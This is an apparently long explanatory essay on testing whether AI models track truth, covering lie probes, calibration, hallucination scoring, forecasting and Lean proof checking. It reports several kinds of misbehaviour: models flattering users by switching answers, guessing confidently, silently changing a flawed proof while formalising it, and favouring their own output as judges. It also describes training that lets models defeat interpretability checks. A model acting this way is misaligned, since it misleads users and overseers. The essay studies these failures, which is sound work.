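In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, better than results from smaller models had suggested.

The same probes failed on sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these cases, close to guessing. A probe trained on data that included sycophantic answers did well, so the model's activity did contain a usable signal. Post-training seems to have made that signal harder to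 find. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before post-training and 0.62 after it.

To catch flattery with a probe, a developer first needs labelled examples of it. It is also unclear whether the model was lying every time it switched its answer. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its verdict rather than hidden it.

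Role-play gave more encouraging results. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had a model of the same size play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible "aether" carries light. They measured how far such claims moved on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. They also challenged the model and counted how often it defended the claims.

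| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that made the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row covers false claims about historical atrocities rather than Darwin's science. The first row shows what one would hope to see if a model were only acting. The probe results and the behaviour don't match perfectly, since the model with the largest shift wasn't the one that defended its claims most often. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track a statement's coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

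Such measurements may become much less informative if developers start to train models against them. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. When they put a false fact in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model, the method produced words such as "false" and "wrong". After they trained the model on documents about thousands of prompted facts, a new false fact produced hardly more of these words than a true one. They then rewarded the model for acting on a prompted fact without mentioning the prompt. This was also their main behavioural test of belief, and they caution that rewarding it makes the test harder to trust.

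### What a person may infer from a probe

A probe gives evidence about what a model has encoded if it has worked on similar statements and its direction affects the model's answers. If the model asserts something that the probe classifies as false, the model may be lying, flattering or playing a role. If it asserts a falsehood that the probe classifies as true, it may have made an honest mistake. A probe can therefore help tell lies from mistakes, but someone still has to compare the model's statements with the world to find the mistakes.

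Even a good probe will raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose that 2% of a model's statements contradict what it has encoded, and that a probe flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 statements, it will flag 1,900 correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so only about 28% of its flags will be right. That is good enough for choosing which statements to check first, but a flag alone is weak grounds for calling a statement a lie.

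All of these methods also depend on people who already know some of the answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their answers from a dictionary and from databases of places and drugs. Burns's method trains without labels, but its formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so someone has to supply known facts to find out, and many more to measure its accuracy. Labels are most useful where truth and common belief differ, as with popular misconceptions and implanted falsehoods, because only those cases can show which of the two a probe has found.

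No such labels exist for disputed questions. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the claim that string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity. A probe trained on statements about cities and drugs would also produce a number for that claim, but nobody can check whether the number is related to the claim's truth until physicists settle the question.

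## Testing whether a model's answers follow the facts

People can check many of a model's answers without looking inside it, although nobody can check whether a probe is right about string theory. A tester can change one thing at a time and see whether the answers change when they should.

### How to set up the test

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a subject, and decide in advance where the correct answers will come from.
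2. Change the facts while keeping the wording the same.
3. Change the wording while keeping the facts the same.
4. Compare the model's confidence with its results, and count how often it declines to answer.

A tester first needs answers that nobody will dispute. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, is a common choice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, each question had to have a single indisputable answer that should not change over time. Monperrus (2026) instead used his own biography, on which he is the best authority. Results on one subject may not carry over to another, so a tester who cares about drug doses should include questions about them.

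The second step tests Nozick's variation condition. To check whether the model uses the information it receives, a tester can give it an invoice for £40, then the same invoice with the amount changed to £400, and ask for the total each time. She can't change facts the model learned in training, such as the capital of France, but she can test that knowledge with questions that differ in one word and have different answers, such as whether Riga is in Latvia and whether Riga is in Peru.

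If every question on a test has the same right answer, a model can get a perfect score by always giving that answer. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) describes a test that uses stories in which somebody makes a tactless remark without knowing the background. The model has to say whether the speaker knew, and the right answer is always "no". LLaMA2-70B got every story right, but it could have done so by answering "no" every time. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, one where the speaker seemed to know, one where the speaker seemed not to know, and one where it was unclear.

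In the third step, the tester must decide which changes are irrelevant. Lopez-Paz quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner, who pointed out that a falling body behaves the same however brightly lit it is, and that much of the early research in any field goes into working out which conditions matter. Changing "a headache" to "a bad headache" may leave the best treatment the same, but changing it to "my baby's headache" does not. The questions should also cover the range of inputs people will give the model. Lopez-Paz notes that a network that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly may fail on four-digit ones.

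Different failures suggest different causes.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same when the fact changes | The model has a default answer, or the new fact never reached it |
| The answer changes with the wording | The model is responding to something else in the question, such as the user's opinion |
| The model gives the same wrong answer however the tester asks | It learned a falsehood or an outdated fact, or the answer key is wrong |
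| The model gives a different answer each time | It is guessing |
| The model is as confident when wrong as when right | Its stated confidence carries no information |
| The model declines questions that it gets right when pressed | It is too cautious |

OpenAI gives the example of a popular chatbot that, when asked for the title of the researcher Adam Kalai's dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Repeating a question easily exposes this kind of guessing, but it won't expose a falsehood that the model has learned well, because it will give the same answer every time.

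### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a tester asks the model how confident it is in each answer, groups the answers by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. A common summary is

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and gets 140 right, then gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The second group is perfectly calibrated, but the first is off by 20 points, so the calibration error is about 13 points.

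One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to state a percentage. Another is to ask the same question 100 times and use the frequency of the most common answer. *SimpleQA*, a summary of the first results from the benchmark of that name, reports that the 2024 models tested were right more often when they were more confident by either measure, but that all of them stated percentages higher than their actual accuracy.

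A model can have a low calibration error and still often make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error. Testers therefore need to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions alongside calibration.

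### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report only the share of right answers. That measure makes any guess a better choice than "I don't know", as does a training reward for correctness alone. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one could score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

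Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The company's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The remedy is the same as in training, a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If it is 60% sure, it can expect

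0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6

from answering, compared with 0 for declining. With this penalty, GPT-5-mini's results come to −0.46 points per question and o4-mini's to −2.10.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a test can show whether the model becomes more careful as the penalty for errors rises. To make the rule easier to follow, they state it as a reward for abstaining. Scoring "I don't know" as 0.75 and an error as 0 gives a model the same reason to abstain as a penalty of 3 for an error.

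In February 2026, they tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if its answers disagree. The table gives the results from runs with no stated scoring rule. The error rates can be calculated from the published scores, because a penalty of 1 per wrong answer lowers a score by exactly the share of wrong answers.

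| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, a modified version picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

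Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models had been given the rule, so they must have been overconfident or failed to apply it.

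Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. An open rubric measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, so a tester still needs ordinary questions to learn how cautious it is by default. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also gives no credit for a useful reply such as "I would guess 1912".

### Whose belief, and which fact

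A tester also has to be clear about which fact the answer should follow. If a patient tells a chatbot that she believes antibiotics cure flu, the chatbot should be able to report that she believes it, even though the belief is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark to test whether language models can separate facts from beliefs. The published study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions.

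One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but all the models did worse when X was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In an interview for Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. When asked what percentage the user believes people use, the chatbot explains that the idea is a myth.

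The models could usually report a false belief as long as it wasn't the user's. Nature Asia's summary of the study (2025) defines "newer" models as those released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o. These models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, but their accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the belief was another person's. They also judged about 91% of plain factual statements correctly, so they could usually tell what was true.

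Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten newer models with public weights, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and replaced "I believe" with 17 other expressions. They varied both whether the claim was true and how the user put it, which combines the second and third steps of the procedure. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones, and with "I vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims.

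The gap also depended on how sure the user claimed to be. The five largest models did well on false claims when users said they were 80% confident or less, but their accuracy on these claims dropped by 18 to 48 points when users said they were "100% confident".

The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43% of the sampled cases, the models checked whether the claim was true, although nobody had asked them to. When the claim was false, they answered correctly 25.1% of the time if they had checked, compared with 75.8% if they hadn't. To test whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table gives the accuracy on false claims.

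| User's expression | No instruction | Checking required | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A one-sentence instruction recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the models could do the task but tended to answer a different question. They went by whether the claim was true when they should have gone by what the user had told them, which is almost the reverse of sycophancy. "Do I believe that X?" is also an odd question, and some people might take it as an invitation to comment on X. The fault would matter most in an assistant that takes notes or records what patients think. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may behave differently, and they warn that the same instruction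 could suppress corrections that users need.

### How often models make things up

How often language models hallucinate depends heavily on the questions. GPT-5 got about 44% of SimpleQA wrong, but when Monperrus tested 29 models on his own biography, the GPT-5 models made nothing up, nor did Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. SimpleQA is hard by design. Its makers accepted most of its questions only after GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered them incorrectly, so a 44% error rate on it doesn't imply that 44% of a chatbot's everyday answers are false.

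Error rates also vary widely between models in professional work. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested four models from 2025 or earlier on analysing the causes of safety incidents. Gemini 2.5 Pro included fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases, and o3 did so in 61%. A hospital that used either figure as the rate for AI in general would have badly misjudged the other model.

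Models make fewer errors when they can search the web for answers that can be found there. The four models tested on SimpleQA used default settings, apparently without search, and the best got 71% right. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that some models achieved nearly 100% on such simple tests, presumably with search. Models make more errors on harder tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of a Google paper, reports that the best models were wrong about a third of the time and that search tools helped.

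Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Developers have since released successors to all the models in these comparisons, so current rates may be lower. Someone choosing a model today would do better to test it on a few hundred questions from her own field, with and without search, than to rely on published rates for older models.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened

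A model may do well on any test with known answers because it saw those answers in training. Forecasting avoids this problem. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its benchmark FutureEval in February, it stressed that nobody yet knows the answers, so they cannot have leaked into training data. A forecast can depend on polls, sales figures and other evidence of what is coming, though not on the event itself.

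The Brier score rewards forecasters for distinguishing stormy days from calm ones, as well as for calibration. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If storms come on 2% of days, a forecaster who gives a 2% chance every day is calibrated and scores 0.0196. Another says 50% on the 4% of days that look threatening, half of which bring storms, and 0% on all the others. She is also calibrated, but she scores 0.01 because she gives stormy days a higher probability than most calm days.

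AI systems improved quickly at forecasting in 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These systems use general language models to read the news and analyse data. Some combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer.

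Metaculus compares people and machines more strictly in a separate contest, where a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The spring 2026 contest had 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The bots lost by 1.25 points per question, compared with 20.03 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points in the next round. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time (p = 0.935).

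That is a near tie, but it doesn't prove the teams are equal, because forecasting scores vary greatly from question to question. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The near tie also applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, credits the bots' success mainly to how much research they can do in half an hour. It adds that they are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability, as people do.

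Developers can also test a bot on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand, then adjust it and try again. This is much faster than waiting for new events, but less reliable, because the bot's language model may have learned the outcomes in training.

A model can't remember the answer to a question about the future, but it can copy someone else's forecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another benchmark (superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the top systems might only be repackaging prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but *The copier line* provides evidence for its objection.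 It calculates that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 entrants did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

A forecast copied from a market price follows the facts, because traders lose money when they ignore them, but it tells a buyer who already has the price nothing new. To find out whether a system adds anything, a tester can withhold market prices and see how much its score falls, or let it bet against the market, where a pure copier would make no profit. According to Hindustan Times, a $100,000 portfolio that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, bet on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% between June and early September. That is encouraging, but over so short a time it could easily be luck.

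## Choosing between proof software, other models and people as checkers

Testing a model on questions with known answers shows how often it makes mistakes, but not whether a new answer is wrong. Finding that out takes a checker, which could be a program, another model or a person. The choice depends mostly on what the checker has access to and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

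### What a working correction route needs

Reynolds distinguishes two ways a correction can affect a model's answer. If chemists corrected a wrong boiling point in 1950 and later textbooks printed the right figure, a model trained on those textbooks inherits the correction. This works only if the people who revised the text were checking it against the facts. Propagandists also revise their material for years, but to make it more persuasive, and a model can inherit those revisions too.

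The other way is a live correction route, a path by which a newly discovered error can reach a system in use and change what it says. Reynolds lists five features that such a route needs:

1. **Target access.** When the relevant fact changes, the change reaches the system.
2. **Detectability.** The system can compare its answer with some standard and register a mismatch.
3. **Independence.** The check doesn't simply reproduce the error it is supposed to catch.
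4. **Attribution.** The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs fixing.
5. **Effective uptake.** The system can improve the answer in time for the improvement to matter.

The features have to form one connected path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that compares it with a separate standard and correctly raises an alert when the thermometer drifts. If everyone ignores the alerts, the first four features are present but the readings stay wrong.

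Suppose a hospital lowers its maximum dose for a drug on Monday morning. A model trained last year still gives the old maximum that afternoon. The table uses the five features to compare the model alone with three ways of adding to it.

| Feature | Model alone | With search | With code execution | With a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target access | No | If it finds the new guideline | Only if the program reads the guideline | If she has seen the new guideline |
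| Detectability | No | If the model compares the guideline with its draft | For failed tests and crashes | Yes |
| Independence | No | Yes | For the arithmetic | Unless she relies on the model's account |
| Attribution | No | Yes, the guideline gives the figure | Often, an error message points to a line | Yes |
| Effective uptake | No | If the model revises its answer | If the model fixes the program and reruns it | If she can block the prescription |

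Search is the obvious addition here, but it can fail without anyone noticing. The index may hold last month's guideline, or the system may retrieve only half of the relevant passage or a similarly worded one about another drug. In all three cases, the answer will still come with a citation. Code execution can calculate a dose from a patient's weight, but it won't correct the outdated maximum. The pharmacist can catch both kinds of error if she has her own access to the guideline and the authority to stop the prescription.

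A correction may also not last. If a doctor tells the model the new maximum, it can use that figure for the rest of the conversation, but the next doctor will get the old one unless the system stores the correction and loads it again.

Reynolds predicts that each addition should help only with the errors its route can reach. He proposes testing this with two sets of clinical questions, one answerable from guidelines and one requiring a current measurement from the patient. Search should help mainly with the first set and a measuring tool with the second. If search helped equally with both, that would count against his distinctions. He has no results from real systems yet, and he accepts that the same pattern would follow from a simpler theory, that systems do better when they receive more relevant information. The five features are therefore better supported as a checklist than as a theory.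 The independence requirement goes furthest beyond the simpler theory, because two checkers can miss different errors even when they receive the same information.

### Errors that a checker repeats

Reynolds measures independence by conditional error overlap, the share of the model's mistakes that a checker repeats. A checker's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure, as an invented example shows. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Two checkers accept or reject each answer, and each gives the right verdict 90% of the time.

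| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct answers rejected | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Right verdicts | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Errors among accepted answers | 60 of 920 (6.5%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |

Checker B is wrong 10% of the time whether the model is right or wrong, so its errors are statistically independent of the model's. Checker A is wrong on only 4% of the answers the model got right but on 60% of those the model got wrong, so it fails most often on the mistakes a checker is needed to catch.

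Even if A stopped rejecting correct answers, which would raise its accuracy to 94%, well above B's, it would still let through 60 errors. Adding a second checker that misses the same errors wouldn't help either. But adding a second checker like B, with errors independent of the first one's, would cut the ten errors B lets through to about one.

B's drawback is that it rejects 50 more correct answers than A does. If a needless rejection did as much harm as a missed error, the two checkers would be equally good. It usually does less harm, because someone can review a rejected answer, while nobody looks again at an accepted one.

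A model that checks itself repeats many of its own errors. When Kalai and colleagues had four models answer SimpleQA questions twice, the overlap in errors was about a third for three of them and two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5.

A checker from another company may share fewer of a model's errors, but some overlap can remain because different models learn from many of the same web pages. The information a checker receives can matter as much as which company made it. Reynolds describes a coding agent made by Anthropic that passes each proposed action to a separate classifier, which blocks actions it judges destructive. Anthropic improved the classifier by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. That plausibly made the classifier's errors more independent of the agent's, but nobody measured this.

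Testing a checker is simple but can take a lot of work. Someone has to get the right answers from another source, use them to find the model's errors, and count how many of those errors the checker accepts. Collecting 100 errors takes about 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 10,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. A checker is therefore harder to test when the model is more accurate.

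### Why mathematics is the strongest case

Checking a mathematical proof requires no access to the outside world, because the proof's correctness depends only on the statement, the axioms and the rules of inference. A computer can have all three, so people can build a checker that shares none of the model's training and is unaffected by how persuasive the argument sounds.

The most widely used proof software is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a bottleneck of trust, because no mathematician can check every result her work relies on. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (2026) recounts that referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but could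 not certify all of it. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer certify it.

Lean relies on a correspondence between proofs and programs. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some whole number r, so a proof that m is even consists of a number a together with a proof that m = a + a. A proof of the theorem is a program. It receives such a proof for m and another for n, with n = b + b, and has to return one for m + n. It can return the number a + b, because

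m + n = (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b)

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. If the program had returned a − b instead, the equation would not hold in general and the kernel would reject the proof. A million-line proof goes through the same process, which takes longer but requires no more trust from the reader.

In mathematics, the test of tracking truth is whether a system rejects false statements that closely resemble true ones. A language model on its own often fails because it can write a plausible proof of something false. A model that releases only what the proof software's kernel has accepted will pass, barring a bug in the kernel, because a false statement has no valid proof. This is the best example of a machine tracking truth. It works however the model found the proof, even by guesswork, and no person has to follow the argument.

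### What Lean leaves to people

The kernel checks that a formal statement, called the specification, follows from the axioms, but it can't check that the statement is the one somebody meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that her sorting program works, and she specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. She also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

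Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. A definition may also differ slightly from the textbook one. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) says that people must still do one part of the job, checking that the formal statement is the intended theorem, and argues that this division of labour becomes more important as expert reviewers fall behind the models.

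If the same model translates a problem into Lean and then proves it, a misreading will appear in both the statement and the proof, and Lean will accept the proof. It is safer for someone else to write the statement, preferably before the model starts work. Reading a statement is usually much quicker than reading a proof, although a statement that depends on hundreds of definitions can take experts weeks.

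People also need to check which axioms a proof uses. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a bug in Lean that made an invalid proof of the theorem appear to have been checked. For a certain input, Lean's definition of a text-slicing function gave an empty string, while the compiled version gave the whole string. A proof could use both results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then derive anything from the contradiction. The bug was not in Lean's kernel. The proof used an option that tells Lean to trust the output of compiled code, and a command that lists a proof's axioms revealed this. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days, but somebody still has to run the command and know which axioms are normal.

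A third gap is between the Lean code and the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version of it. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and produced code that Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as a check of the original proof would have been misled.

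They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced in September 2026. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Another bound has a different form in the code and a different proof. These mismatches don't undermine the main result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A physicist can therefore rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger bound in her own work will have to check it herself.

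Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No computer can solve the halting problem, which is the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, but people and models can still translate particular papers well.

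### Seven hundred manuscripts and a committee

A model can produce proofs faster than anyone can formalise or read them, as OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 shows. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). A typical result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

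Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean code, by the repository's own count. Other counts are a little higher. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026) cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were released without full verification. By any of these counts, a proof kernel had checked several hundred manuscripts, but several hundred others had no check beyond whatever auditing OpenAI had managed.

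OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The three probably had no complete Lean proofs of their main results. With such proofs, the results would have stood despite the error, and OpenAI could have repaired the written arguments instead of withdrawing the manuscripts. It revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some of them. The mathematician Alex Townsend said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

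Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs without Lean code. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, Infobae reports. For someone deciding how far to trust an unformalised proof, the most useful figure would be how often the model marked a failed attempt as a success.

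Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but people still have to find time to judge whether it was worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

The Yang–Mills result, which OpenAI announced on October 26, was a harder test of the specification. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it exists as rigorous mathematics is the first half of a famous prize problem. The model produced about a million lines of Lean and a written proof of 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean formalisation matched the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that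 a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026).

That is how the division of labour should work, though it sounds like an odd thing for referees to admit. The kernel had already checked the million lines, and the physicists spent their time on what it couldn't check.

They did not settle the matter for everyone. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Peter Woit objects that the official statement of the problem excludes the kind of existence that OpenAI proved. That kind rests on a compactness argument, which shows that some selection from a series of better and better approximations approaches a limit. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has no limit, but taking every other term gives a limit of 0 or 1, depending on the starting term. Compactness alone therefore does not show whether there is only one limit or what properties a limit has. The official statement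 accepts a compactness argument only with further results about the limit, and Woit says OpenAI has not supplied comparable ones.

Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement, called the proof a "very important milestone", which is hard to reconcile with Woit's description of it as a publicity stunt. But one can think the theorem important and still doubt that it is the one the prize asks for. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. If he is right about the wording of the problem, the mistake is in those claims, where no proof checker could have found it. More computing won't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't depend on an error in the Lean code.

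### Judging without a proof checker

Proof software can't check most of the answers people want from models. Nobody can formally prove that one research proposal is more promising than another, or that a report has picked out the right findings. A person or another model has to judge these answers.

Baig, Joren and Benton compared models and people as judges in *TASTE* (August 2026). They used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and measured how often a judge's choice of the better proposal matched experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match them 50% of the time.

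Sixty per cent of 92 is about 55 pairs, and random guessing would get at least that many right about 4% of the time. This was the best of the models tested, so even its 60% may be partly luck. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and one below it. These models can do research-level mathematics, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain their scores.

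The experts' labels are opinions, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. That seems an unlikely explanation of scores near 50%, because a judge with good but unusual taste should still agree with experts about the clearly bad proposals. The 77% is also a reason for caution about human checkers, since it means people would disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

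Suppose the labels are correct, the two figures are each judge's accuracy, and the judges' errors are independent. When the person and the model agree, they are right 83% of the time. When they disagree, the person is right 69% of the time, so the model's vote should never change the decision. It can still help in choosing which pairs deserve a second human opinion. Three such models with independent errors would outweigh the person if they all disagreed with her, but only barely (1.5³ = 3.4 against odds of 0.77/0.23 = 3.3). Models trained on similar text are unlikely to be that independent.

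Epoch AI, a research group, looked at a wider range of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Someone choosing between them by Epoch's index of benchmarks would miss this difference, because their scores on it are roughly level.

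The models' weaknesses in research tasks were mostly in judgement. They stuck with their first attempt, reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also favoured their own output over better work by people, which makes them less reliable as checkers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had found a similar bias in much older models. As training made a model better at recognising its own text, the model favoured that text more strongly. Hiding the author's name may therefore not prevent the bias, and a model is a particularly poor judge when its own work is one of the candidates.

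One result suggests that research may not need human judges throughout. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

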